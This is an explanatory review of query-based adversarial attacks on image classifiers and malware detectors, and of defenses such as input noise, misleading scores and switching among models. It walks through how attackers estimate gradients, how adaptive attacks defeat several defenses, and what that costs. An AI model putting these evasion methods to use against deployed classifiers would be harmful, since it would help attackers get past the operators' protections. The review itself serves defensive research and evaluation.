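# Randomized outputs, misleading scores and switching models as defenses against query-based attacks

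## How an attacker estimates a gradient from a model's answers

A query-based attack fools a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and comparing the answers. The attacker needs only the access that any customer of an online service has, not a copy of the model or knowledge of its internals. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label from a fixed list. Since 2017 researchers have proposed defenses that leave the classifier largely unchanged but make its answers harder to learn from by adding random noise, altering the returned scores, or changing which model replies. How well these defenses work depends on how the attacker uses the answers.

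### The margin

The last stage of a classifier computes one number for each class, the logit, which can be any size and either sign. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that class i with logit zᵢ gets

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest score, whether the scores are logits or probabilities.

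An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person still sees the same picture, but the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers define "slightly" with a perturbation limit. In these attacks, each pixel value can usually change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. This limits the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Some experiments instead limit the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and their results cannot be compared with those obtained under an ℓ∞ limit.

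To track progress, the attacker computes the margin loss:

f(x) = score of the correct class − highest other score

The margin is positive while the classifier is right, and the attack succeeds when it falls below zero. (A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label. It uses the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, and it is harder. The attacks below are untargeted unless the text says otherwise.)

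An attacker who receives probabilities instead of logits can still compute the margin exactly, because the logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For example, if an image has a margin of 2.0 logits, the correct class is about 7.4 times as probable as the runner-up.

### Measuring a slope from outside

With full access to the model, an attacker would simply calculate the gradient, the list of rates at which the margin changes as each pixel value changes, and step against it. From outside, the attacker has to measure. The procedure is to pick a random direction u, meaning one random number from a standard normal distribution for every pixel value, move the image a small distance μ along it, and compare the two margins:

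g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] u / μ

This is the finite-difference estimator, and μ is the probe step. Dividing the difference by μ gives the slope of the margin along u, and multiplying that slope by u gives a vector g in image space. If the margin fell, the slope is negative and g points opposite to u, so a step against g moves along u, the direction that lowers the margin.

One random direction gives very little information about the gradient for a color image with 150,000 pixel values, but averaging the estimates from many directions approximates it well. When μ is small, f(x + μu) − f(x) is close to μ times the dot product of the gradient with u, so entry i of g is close to the sum, over all pixel values k, of (∂f/∂xₖ)uₖuᵢ. The entries of u are independent, with mean zero and variance one, so uₖuᵢ averages to zero when k and i differ and to one when they are the same. The average of entry i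 over many directions is therefore close to ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is entry i of the gradient.

Nesterov (2011) proved in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that, for any positive μ, the average of g is exactly the gradient of a blurred copy of f, whose value at each point is the mean of f over random probes around that point. As μ shrinks, the blur disappears and the average approaches the true gradient.

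That is a reason to make μ tiny, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that if μ is too small, noise in the system can swamp the difference between the two readings. They meant noise that arises in ordinary practice, but a defender can add noise on purpose. They also show that the squared error of a one-direction estimate grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and that no choice of μ removes this error. Averaging over b directions divides the main part of the error by b but requires b times as many probes.

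The best-known attack of this kind uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) adapted for the purpose. The attack queries the model at pairs of points, x + μu and x − μu, and averages over a batch of directions u to estimate the gradient. It then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount against the sign of the corresponding entry in the estimate and clips the result to the perturbation limit.

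### Random search

An attacker can also skip the slope altogether. Random search, which goes back to work by Rastrigin in 1963, tries a random change and asks whether the margin fell:

h = f(x + μu) − f(x); keep the change if h < 0, otherwise discard it

Only the sign of h matters. The standard example is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each color channel of each stripe up or down by the full perturbation limit. At every later step it picks a square patch at a random position and shifts each color channel within the patch, again by the full limit and in a random direction. The squares first cover 5% of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule. The size of the square serves as the probe step. The attack stores the lowest margin seen so far, so each step takes one query.

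The shape of the patch strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. The networks in these tests scan an image with small square filters, and a solid square completely overlaps more of those filters than any other patch of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack needed 73 queries on average when it used squares with one sign per color channel, compared with 401 when they scattered the same number of altered pixels at random and gave each its own sign.

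An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot see the margin, but can still find a point where the label flips. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) showed how to estimate the direction of the boundary at that point by checking which random probes flip the label. Such decision-based attacks usually need far more queries than score-based attacks, which use the returned scores.

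### One reading, in numbers

The image in the earlier example has a margin of 2.0. The attacker probes it along u with μ = 0.01, which changes the true margin by −0.03, so a model that returns its true scores gives a margin of 1.97. With random search, the attacker measures h = −0.03 and keeps the modified image. With the finite-difference estimator, the attacker divides h by 0.01, gets a slope of −3 along u, and moves in the same direction. If every step reduced the margin by 0.03, it would reach zero after 67 steps.

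The attack depends on measuring that 0.03 difference correctly, and it is only 1.5% of the margin. Suppose the second answer is off by 0.04 and gives 2.01 instead of 1.97. Random search then rejects a good step. The estimator does worse, because dividing by 0.01 multiplies the error by a hundred. It computes a slope of +1, so the attacker moves in a direction that increases the margin.

If the runner-up is the only other class with a significant probability, a margin of 1.97 gives the correct class a probability of 87.8% and a margin of 2.01 gives it 88.2%, a change an honest user would hardly notice. Every defense in this field tries to exploit the fact that the user wants the label and a rough confidence, while the attacker needs the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

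### What an attack costs when nobody defends

The attacks need few queries against a model with no such protection. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack succeeded on 100% of the images and needed 74.16 queries on average. NES succeeded on 99.34% and needed 1,406.45.

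NES spends most of its queries on averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues used 60 samples per step, so if each sample is one query, the average successful attack takes about two dozen steps. By a rough calculation, an estimate averaged over 60 random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The attack still works because a step that moves slightly more than half of the 150,000 pixel values in the right direction lowers the margin. A defense that only makes the estimate somewhat worse may therefore not stop the attack.

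The queries cost little and take little time. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues cited a commercial image-screening service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance. At that price, an average Square Attack costs 18 cents and an average NES attack costs $3.38. Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, which is enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes.

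Other researchers have run Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50 under the same perturbation limit, including Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Their results agree well when converted to the same units.

| Source | Result as published | Attack success rate | Average queries | Query budget |
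|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | failure rate 0.0% | 100% | 73 | 10,000 |
| Qin and colleagues | failure rate 0.0 | 100% | 76.5 | 10,000 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | success rate 100% | 100% | 74.16 | 10,000 |
| Javeri and colleagues | success rate 99.47% | 99.47% | 133.90 | 1,000 |

The last result is the outlier. A smaller budget can explain the missing half a percent, but not the higher average, because cutting off the longest attacks can only lower the average. Something else must differ, perhaps the model version or the attack settings. A twofold difference in query counts between papers is therefore weak evidence of anything. Javeri and colleagues also attacked ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, and Square Attack still succeeded on 97.90% of images, so the weakness is not limited to ResNet-50.

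### Converting between measures

Papers in this field report three different measures, and a reader who mixes them up will draw false conclusions. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors within its budget. The failure rate is 100% minus that. Accuracy under attack, which many papers call robust accuracy, counts all the images, including those that the classifier got wrong with no help from anyone:

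accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. It is 74.9% for the ResNet-50 that Qin and colleagues used. If an attack on that model had a success rate of 60%, the same result could be reported as a failure rate of 40% or an accuracy under attack of about 30%.

Query counts can also mislead. The averages above cover only successful attacks, so a defense that stops attacks on difficult images but not on easy ones can lower the average. Averages also hide skew. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a mean of 73 queries on ResNet-50 but a median of 11. The count also depends on the attack's goal. The original NES experiments needed a median of 11,550 queries, many times the figure above, largely because the attacks were targeted, though they also used a different network.

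### What the attacker may do, and where the defender can act

A defense's strength depends on which attackers it can withstand, so researchers state a threat model, which lists what the attacker can know and do. In a typical one, from Dashtbani and colleagues, the attacker knows which defense is running and how it works, can choose each query based on earlier answers, and can send the same image repeatedly. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or the defense's random draws, and is limited to 10,000 queries per image.

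It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defense, because the designs are public and a defense that fails once somebody reads the paper is not worth much. An attack that uses this knowledge is called an adaptive attack. The choice of the attacker's query budget is more arbitrary. At the 2018 price, 10,000 queries cost $24, and a defense that made Square Attack fifty times as expensive would raise the average cost per image to about $9. That might deter someone who needs a million adversarial images, but not someone who needs one. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough repeated observations could remove the effect of their randomness, but they argue that the extra queries cost more and make the attack easier to detect.

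Within these rules, the defender tries to spoil the comparison between 2.0 and 1.97. The two numbers give the attacker a true slope only if the same fixed function produced both and that function is the real margin. The defender can break those conditions by adding a little random noise to each image before classification, or by disturbing the model's parameters or the intermediate features it computes. The defender can also change the scores after the model has made its prediction. If this post-processing keeps the predicted label, it doesn't affect clean accuracy, but it also gives no protection against decision-based attacks. Finally, the defender can keep several models and vary which one answers, so that the 2.0 comes from one model and the reply to the probe from another.

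## Switching among models between queries, from 2017

Network engineers used moving-target defense before anyone applied the idea to classifiers. A server can keep changing its internet address so that attack traffic goes to the wrong place, and an operating system can load programs at random positions in memory. The defense is meant to keep attackers from gaining an advantage by spending time studying a system, since what they learn is useful only until the system changes.

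Switching classifiers is only loosely analogous to changing network addresses. A packet sent to an old address reaches nothing, but a query sent to a different classifier still gets an answer from a model trained for the same task. Such models tend to share weaknesses, so an adversarial example built for one often fools another, which researchers call transfer. If the defender draws a model at random for every query, an attacker learns something new by repeating a query. If a fixed rule picks the model, or the defender changes models only occasionally, a repeated query gets the same answer and the attacker has no noise to remove.

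### A random draw for every query

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) brought the idea to neural networks. The defender trains several networks for the same task and draws one at random for each image. To set the odds, the defender builds an attack against each network and measures how often each attack fools each network. The defender then computes the odds that give the highest accuracy against an attacker who knows them and chooses the most effective attack. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The expected share of hostile users determines how much accuracy on ordinary images the defender will give up.

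Sengupta and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with three networks of different types. They attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the signs of a network's gradient. If every user is hostile, the game assigns the networks probabilities of 27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5%. At these probabilities, the measured fooling rates imply that each of the three attacks fools the system on about 71% of images, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one. If the networks were chosen with equal probability, the best attack would succeed on 76%, and the strongest single network would fail on 88.4%.

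They also tested six ImageNet networks against universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images. Switching among the networks gave 42% accuracy under attack, compared with about 20% for most of them on their own.

Drawing uniformly at random can also do worse than always using the strongest network. The team repeated the MNIST test after adversarial training, which is training on adversarial examples with the correct labels. By their figures, the worst attack now fooled the strongest network on 20% of images and a uniform draw on 23%, because the draw sometimes picked a weaker network. Drawing with the computed odds avoids this, but only for attacks the defender has already measured. All the attacks used the gradient of one known network, and no attacker queried the switching system.

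In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) randomized part of a single network instead. They trained five copies of a network from different random starting points, kept the lower layers of each as parallel channels, and discarded the upper layers. They then attached one new upper part to all five channels and briefly retrained the whole network so that the upper part would work with any channel. Each time the network runs, it uses one channel chosen at random.

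The main test was the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which follows the gradient over many steps to find a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, it succeeded 100% of the time against an ordinary network and 22.2% of the time against five channels. With five channels, accuracy on unaltered images was 78.73%, compared with an average of 78.97% for the five original networks.

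This test again gave the attacker full access to the model, but it was easy for the defense because each gradient came from whichever channel was active, and Wang and colleagues report no attack that averaged over the channels. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) explains that an attack on a randomly chosen model should look for a change to the input that lowers the average accuracy over all the models. An algorithm that can miss such a change when one exists makes the defense look stronger than it is.

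### What a switch does to a finite difference

Neither team measured what an attacker with only query access would see, but it can be calculated. Let model A, with margin f, answer a fraction p of the queries, and let model B, with margin f̃, answer the rest, with a fresh draw each time. One answer then takes one of two values, and its variance is p(1 − p)(f − f̃)². A finite difference subtracts two such answers. The draws are independent, so the variances add, and dividing the difference by the probe step μ divides the variance by μ²:

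extra variance of the slope ≈ 2p(1 − p)(f − f̃)² / μ²

Javeri and colleagues derive this term in an appendix. The approximation treats the gap between the models as the same at the image and the probe, which is reasonable when μ is small.

In the running example, the image has a margin of 2.0 and the probe lowers it by 0.03. Suppose those figures belong to model A, that model B gives the same image a margin of 2.4, that the probe lowers B's margin by 0.03 as well, and that each model answers half the time. There are four equally likely outcomes:

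| Answer for the image | Answer for the probe | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2.00 | A: 1.97 | −0.03 |
| B: 2.40 | B: 2.37 | −0.03 |
| A: 2.00 | B: 2.37 | +0.37 |
| B: 2.40 | A: 1.97 | −0.43 |

The average is −0.03, which is the true change. The standard deviation is √0.08, or about 0.28, more than nine times the size of that change. After dividing by μ = 0.01, the attacker estimates the slope as −3, +37 or −43, when it is really −3. A smaller probe step makes the error in the slope larger, as it does with any other noise.

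The variance overstates the protection. Half of the comparisons use the same model twice and are exactly right, and half of the others have the right sign by chance. Random search needs only the sign, so it decides correctly 75% of the time. Bell-shaped noise with the same variance would leave it correct only 54% of the time. With M equally likely models, 1/M of the comparisons use the same model twice. If the gaps between the models are all larger than the signal, the sign is right 60% of the time with five models and 55% with ten.

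Square Attack should do better still, because it compares each new answer with the lowest margin seen so far. Once that record is A's 2.00, the attack discards every answer from B as too high and compares A's answers correctly. It therefore works against A alone and needs about twice as many queries as without the defense. With ten equally likely models it would need about ten times as many, raising an average of 74 queries to about 740, still far below a budget of 10,000. The resulting image is certain to fool only the model with the lowest margin, but that may be enough for an attacker who can resubmit it.

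An attacker who sees scores can also work out which model answered. Sending the image a few times returns only 2.0 or 2.4, and a probe returns 1.97 or 2.37, so the attacker can easily compare each model's score for the probe with the same model's score for the image. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) warn in *Morphence-2.0* that an attacker who guesses the number of models in a pool could similarly use the pattern of predictions to map which one handles each query.

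Averaging the answers works without sorting them. Their mean is the margin of the mixture, pf + (1 − p)f̃, an ordinary function with gradient p∇f + (1 − p)∇f̃. In the example, repeating the pair of queries about 90 times reduces the spread to the size of the signal. The mixture's gradient is zero only where the two models' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel. Javeri and colleagues prove that when the two gradients are at an angle θ, a very small random step changes the models' margins in opposite directions with probability θ/π. For gradients at right angles, this happens half the time, yet a small enough step down the mixture's gradient still lowers both margins.

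### One input that fools every model

Some models may still classify an image correctly when its average margin is low. An average of −0.1 could come from −0.9 on A and +0.7 on B, and the attack would then fail whenever B handled the query. To succeed reliably, an attacker needs a common adversarial example, one input that fools every model in the pool. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, criticized MTDeep because they considered it possible to construct such an input when there are only three to six candidate networks, all known to the attacker.

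MTDeep's own measurements support them. The universal perturbation built for ResNet-152 fooled that network on 84.0% of images and each of the other five networks on between 45.5% and 63.4%. An attack aimed at all six would presumably do better.

Sengupta and colleagues anticipated the difficulty and proposed a measure they call differential immunity. For each attack, they take the highest and lowest fooling rates across the networks, in percent, and compute

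(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1)

The set's score is the lowest value over all the attacks. It is 1 if every attack completely defeats one network and leaves another untouched, and near 0 if some attack works equally well on all of them. The three MNIST networks scored only 0.29, even though they were of different types. The team left how to build sets with high immunity as an open problem.

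Adding more models helps, with diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues lowered the success rate of C&W to 12.1% with nine channels, but most of the improvement came from the first four or five. Amich and colleagues measured transfer for examples built with SPSA, a query-based attack that estimates slopes by finite differences. In a pool of CIFAR-10 models derived from one network, an example that fooled one model also fooled another 84% of the time. Retraining each model on differently transformed images reduced this rate only to 78%. On MNIST, the same retraining reduced it from 52% to 40%.

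### Pools that follow a rule and change now and then

Song and colleagues wanted to keep the models themselves secret. If cars or other devices all leave the factory with the same network, an attacker can extract it from one device and study it. To make each new model, their design, fMTD (the f stands for "fork"), randomly changes the parameters of the factory network and retrains the result. Each device makes, for example, 20 models this way and classifies each image by majority vote. If the models disagree too much, the device can also raise an alarm and ask a person. Making 20 models for road signs took about 45 minutes on a small embedded computer, and the device can replace old models when it is idle.

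The vote follows a fixed rule, so the same image always gets the same answer until the next replacement. Someone sending queries therefore faces an ordinary classifier made of 20 parts. A faster variant adds some randomness. It polls three randomly chosen models first and stops as soon as enough of them agree.

Song and colleagues tested fMTD only with C&W examples built on the factory network. All of them fooled that network, but they fooled a newly trained one only 6.7% of the time on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on German road signs. With 20 models and suitable settings, the vote gave the correct label for 98% of the adversarial images on both CIFAR-10 and the road signs. These examples used the least distortion that C&W needs, and Song and colleagues found that examples with more distortion transfer more often. An attacker who sent queries to the device would not depend on transfer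 from the factory network.

Morphence, first published in 2021, makes its models in a similar way but limits how long they stay in use. Amich and colleagues perturb the parameters of a base network, retrain each copy on shifted or rotated images, and adversarially train some of the copies. In their experiments, a pool held ten models, all of which run on each query, and the system returns the answer of the most confident one. After 1,000 queries, the defender replaces the pool with a new one. Morphence-2.0 adds a detector that sends unusual-looking inputs to the adversarially trained models and all other inputs to the remaining models.

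*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that leading ensembles that run every model need four to five times more computation. It recommends picking one model at random instead, which takes less computation because only that model runs.

Picking the most confident model is also a fixed rule, and it creates little of the mismatch calculated above. Two nearby images usually go to the same model. Where the choice switches from one model to another, the two are equally confident, so the top score hardly changes. The detector in Morphence-2.0 can cause a larger jump when a probe crosses its threshold, but that jump is the same every time.

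| Design | Which model answers | Same image sent twice | Attacks in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | random draw with computed odds | answer can change | FGSM, C&W and universal perturbations, built on single networks |
| Block Switching | random channel on each run | answer can change | FGSM and C&W with full access |
| fMTD | majority vote, models replaced when idle | same answer until replacement | C&W examples transferred from the factory network |
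| Morphence, Morphence-2.0 | most confident model, new pool after 1,000 queries | same answer until renewal | three attacks transferred from the base network, and SPSA by query |

Only the Morphence experiments included an attack that queried the defended system. Under the SPSA attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 39.0% for an undefended network, 59.1% for a single adversarially trained network and 62.8% for the first version of Morphence, which had nine adversarially trained models in its pool of ten. Most of the improvement therefore came from adversarial training, and the moving pool added less than four points. Morphence-2.0 reached 75.1% with its stricter detector setting, which lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 79.4%. On MNIST, the pool made a much larger difference, raising accuracy from 59.4% with adversarial training alone to 97.8%.

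The SPSA attack was weak, though. It succeeded on only 53% of the images that the undefended network classified correctly, leaving 39.0% accuracy, even though it could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. Javeri and colleagues ran Square Attack on a different undefended CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, and it succeeded on 99.38% of images. The Morphence results are therefore weak evidence of how the pool would withstand a good query attack.

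Renewing the pool of models also gave little protection on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. Amich and colleagues built SPSA examples against one pool and tried the successful ones on the next four pools. About 13% still worked on MNIST, compared with about 79% on CIFAR-10, so an attack on CIFAR-10 that was interrupted by a renewal could probably keep most of its progress.

An attack may finish before the pool is replaced, since 1,000 queries are enough for about 13 average Square Attacks on an undefended classifier. Replacing pools more often would help, but the defender has to train the new ones in time. According to Amich and colleagues, the number of pools in reserve, times the queries per pool, times the seconds per query, must exceed the time needed to train a new pool. At 1,800 requests a minute, the rate that Google's service accepted in 2019, a pool would last 33 seconds. The defender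 would then need to train ten new networks every 33 seconds or let each pool answer many more queries.

### Query attacks on switching malware detectors

The most direct test of these designs comes from another field, malware detection. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, rebuilt MTDeep, fMTD (which they call DeepMTD), Morphence and a fourth design, StratDef, as malware detectors. StratDef picks a model at random from a set chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Each detector takes as input a long list of features, each marked present or absent in the program, and returns only a label. The attacker takes a malicious program, adds features found in harmless ones and removes others at random where the program's function allows it, and queries the detector until the label changes.

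Against all the defenses tested, including voting and a single adversarially trained network, this simple attack succeeded on average 72% of the time on one Android dataset, 69% on a Windows dataset and 90.3% on a second Android dataset. Most defenses failed within 100 to 150 queries. StratDef did better on the first Android dataset, where the attack succeeded about 20% of the time. An attacker who also had the training data, and could add the features most common in harmless programs first, often evaded StratDef and Morphence as well.

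Rashid and Such then submitted each successful program 100 times. Every submission got past MTDeep, fMTD and Morphence, which hardly changed between queries. MTDeep's game put all the probability on one network, so it always used that network. fMTD made new models only when the system was idle, and its predictions hardly varied. Morphence stayed the same until it reached its query limit. StratDef did change its answers, and successful programs got through about 54% of the time on two of the datasets, but every time on the first Android dataset.

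Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker can detect when Morphence changes its pool. They sent the same program up to 10,000 times, noted when the label changed, and concluded that the pool lasted at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish each attack before the change. They recommend that the defender renew models at timed or random intervals, because users can control the timing if renewal depends on the number of queries. They also recommend that the pool mix neural networks with other kinds of model, such as random forests.

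These experiments show that a defense designed to be random can behave like a fixed one in practice. They do not test the noise that switching adds to finite-difference estimates, because the attacker saw no scores and could not take small probe steps with features that are either present or absent.

By 2026, the analysis of switching had led Javeri and colleagues to a defense that does not switch. They consider a defender who returns the true scores with probability p and misleading scores otherwise. Their bound on the attacker's progress includes the variance from switching, which is greatest at p = 0.5, and the effect of the misleading slope, which grows as p falls. They argue for p = 0, where every answer comes from the misleading function and the variance disappears.

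## Adding random noise to every query

Switching between models makes an attacker's comparisons noisy, but the defender has to train and store several networks. Adding random noise to each query has much the same effect and needs only one network. The noise can also take any value, so an attacker cannot sort the answers by the model that gave them.

Defenses before 2021 had already added noise at prediction time, either to stop attackers with full access to the model or to prove that no small change to an input could alter its label. These defenses needed a lot of noise, and the proofs usually relied on a standard deviation of at least 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, argued that much less noise is enough against an attacker who can only send queries. Their Small Noise Defense adds an independent normal draw with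 a standard deviation of 0.01 or even 0.001 to every pixel value, which takes one line of code.

A function of one variable illustrates the effect. An attacker tries to compare the function at 1.000 and 1.001, but the defender adds 0.08 to the first input and −0.03 to the second, so the model evaluates it at 1.080 and 0.971. The attacker believes the second point is 0.001 to the right of the first, but it is 0.109 to the left, about a hundred times as far away.

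A few months later, Qin and colleagues studied the same operation under the name Random Noise Defense and gave a theory of when it should work.

### What noise does to a comparison

Noise on the output is the simplest case. Suppose the defender adds independent noise of spread σ to each margin the attacker reads. As with random switching, the variances of the two readings add, so the difference has a spread of σ√2, and dividing by the probe step gives:

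spread of the error in the slope = σ√2 / μ

In the running example, a probe with μ = 0.01 lowers a margin of 2.0 by 0.03. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives the measured difference a standard deviation of 0.14, nearly five times the signal. The true slope is −3, and the error in the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 14. Random search makes the right decision 58% of the time. For an honest user, if the true confidence is 88%, about two replies in three would show a confidence between 87% and 89%, and the label would change only if the noise were at least 20 standard deviations from its mean.

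If the defender adds the noise to each class score separately, each margin contains two noisy scores, so the difference between two margins has a spread of 2σ, or 0.2.

Square Attack's stored record helps it against model switching but hurts it against random noise, because the lowest of many noisy readings tends to be below the true margin. After 100 readings of an image whose true margin is 2.0, the record would typically be about 1.75. A step that lowers the true margin by 0.03 would then beat the record only about 1% of the time, so the search nearly stops.

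### Why the ratio of noise to step matters

When the defender adds noise to the image, the model evaluates f(x + νv) instead of f(x), where v is a vector of standard normal draws, generated anew for each query, and ν is the standard deviation of the defense noise. Over short distances the margin f is approximately linear, so the noise changes each reading with standard deviation ν‖∇f‖, where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. A random probe with standard deviation μ changes the margin with standard deviation μ‖∇f‖. The difference between two readings includes two independent noise draws, so its noise is √2 ν/μ times the typical signal, regardless of the gradient's length.

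Output noise behaves differently, because it has the same size everywhere. It hides a gentle slope well and a steep one badly.

A slope of −3 along a random direction is typical of a gradient of length 3. In the running example, input noise with ν = 0.01 would therefore give each reading a spread of 0.03 and the difference between two readings a spread of 0.042. Byun and colleagues evaluated each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images 100 times with the same amount of noise and found that the probability margin had an average spread of 0.04. The probe in the running example lowers the probability margin by only about 0.006.

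Qin and colleagues analyzed the estimator that the attacker ends up with:

g = [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] u / μ

The attacker is now descending the smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over the defender's noise, with some further blurring from the probes. Their first theorem bounds the average squared gradient of this blurred function over Q steps. With the best constant step size, the bound is proportional to

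γ(ν/μ) / √Q, where γ(α) = α + √2/2

The squared length of the estimate contributes a factor of ½ + √2α + α², which equals γ(α)². To keep the bound fixed, the attacker must increase Q in proportion to γ(α)². Compared with an undefended model, Q grows by a factor of 1.3 when the noise is a tenth of the probe step, 5.8 when they are equal and 229 when the noise is ten times the step.

For random search, Qin and colleagues bound the chance that noise reverses the sign of h, the true change in the margin:

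P(wrong decision) ≤ 2L₀ν√d / |h|

Here d is the number of pixel values and L₀ is the Lipschitz constant, the most the margin can change per unit of distance. The noise vector is about ν√d long, so on average it changes each of the two readings by at most L₀ν√d. The sign can change only if the two changes add up to at least |h|. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives the bound.

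### What the bounds leave open

Qin and colleagues concluded that a higher ratio of noise to step makes attacks slower, but their two theorems do not prove this because both give only upper bounds. The first guarantees that an attack will do no worse than a certain amount. Noise weakens that guarantee, but the attack could still do much better than guaranteed. Proving that the attacker needs more queries would require a lower bound on the number of queries. The first theorem also concerns how soon the attacker reaches a flat point of the blurred loss, but an attack may change the label long before that point or may never change it.

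The second bound is uninformative in the range where the defense should work. By the definition of L₀, |h| is at most L₀μ‖u‖, which is about L₀μ√d. Substituting this maximum shows that the bound is at least 2ν/μ. Once ν reaches half of μ, the bound is 1 or more, and every probability satisfies it. Qin and colleagues advise the defender to use noise at least as large as the attacker's step, which falls in this range.

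Even that calculation is generous, because |h| approaches its maximum only if the probe points along the steepest direction. A random normal probe typically changes the margin by no more than about L₀μ. The bound is then at least 2√d ν/μ. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, this passes 1 when the noise is only about 1/775 of the probe step.

The straight-line approximation gives an actual probability. The true change and the noise in the difference are both normally distributed, with spreads of μ‖∇f‖ and √2 ν‖∇f‖, so

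P(wrong decision) = arctan(√2 ν/μ) / π

The attacker errs 4.5% of the time when ν is a tenth of μ, 20% when it is half of μ, 30% when they are equal and 48% when ν is ten times μ. The error rate approaches 50%, the rate of random guessing, but never exceeds it, so beyond some point adding more noise barely helps the defender.

By a similar calculation, noise multiplies the variance of gradient estimates by about 1 + 2(ν/μ)², so the attacker needs three times as many random directions for the same accuracy when ν = μ and about 200 times as many when ν = 10μ. This supports Qin and colleagues' claim that the ratio matters, provided the margin is nearly straight over these distances. The calculation is not enough to predict how often an attack will fail, because NES can succeed with very poor gradient estimates.

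### Attackers who take larger steps

Qin and colleagues tested noise spreads (ν) of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 against probe steps (μ) from 0.0001 to 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Attacks generally failed more often with larger ν and less often with larger μ, as the theory predicts. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, NES failed on 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.2% of ImageNet images. When both were 0.01, it almost always succeeded. By the calculation above, that setting requires three times as many directions, and 10,000 queries were evidently enough.

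The attacker can respond with a larger probe step. If μ rises from 0.01 to 0.1 in the running example, the signal grows from 0.03 to about 0.3, while input noise with ν = 0.01 still gives the difference a spread of 0.042. The attacker can try several step sizes without knowing ν. In a separate comparison with ν = 0.02, Qin and colleagues used the best step size for each attack and let the attacker average repeated answers. NES then failed on only 5% of CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet and 24.5% of ImageNet images with a ResNet-50.

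Larger steps blur the gradient estimate more, so a change to the image that lowers the blurred margin may not lower the real one. In Qin and colleagues' analysis, keeping the blurred function within ε of the smoothed loss requires μ to be at most ε/(L₀√d), a limit that shrinks as images get larger. With μ = 0.1, the probe typically changes a pixel value by twice the usual perturbation limit. Byun and colleagues had already raised the same objection to larger steps.

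*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects on CIFAR-10, using a VGG-19 network with input noise and a limit of 1,000 queries. Under the NES attack, the network's accuracy was 93.4% with a probe step of 0.001, 89.5% with 0.01, 88.0% with 0.1 and 93.6% with 0.2, so the attack worked best with an intermediate step. This was a weak test of the defense, though, because even the undefended network was still 68.8% accurate after 1,000 queries of NES.

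For Square Attack, the papers treat the size of the square as μ. A ratio of 1 has no particular meaning here, because ν measures brightness and μ measures area. Nguyen and colleagues found that starting with squares covering 30% of the image instead of 5% reduced accuracy under attack from 30.6% to 27.0% for the noisy VGG-19 and from 63.0% to 47.1% for a vision transformer (ViT). Starting at 10% raised both accuracies.

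In the same experiments, SignHunter, an attack that flips the signs of parts of the perturbation, produced the most dramatic result. It reduced the noisy VGG-19's accuracy to 22.7% with a step of 0.05 and to 1.2% with a step of 0.1. This result is harder to interpret than the others because SignHunter's step equals the perturbation limit, so the larger step also let the attacker change the image twice as much.

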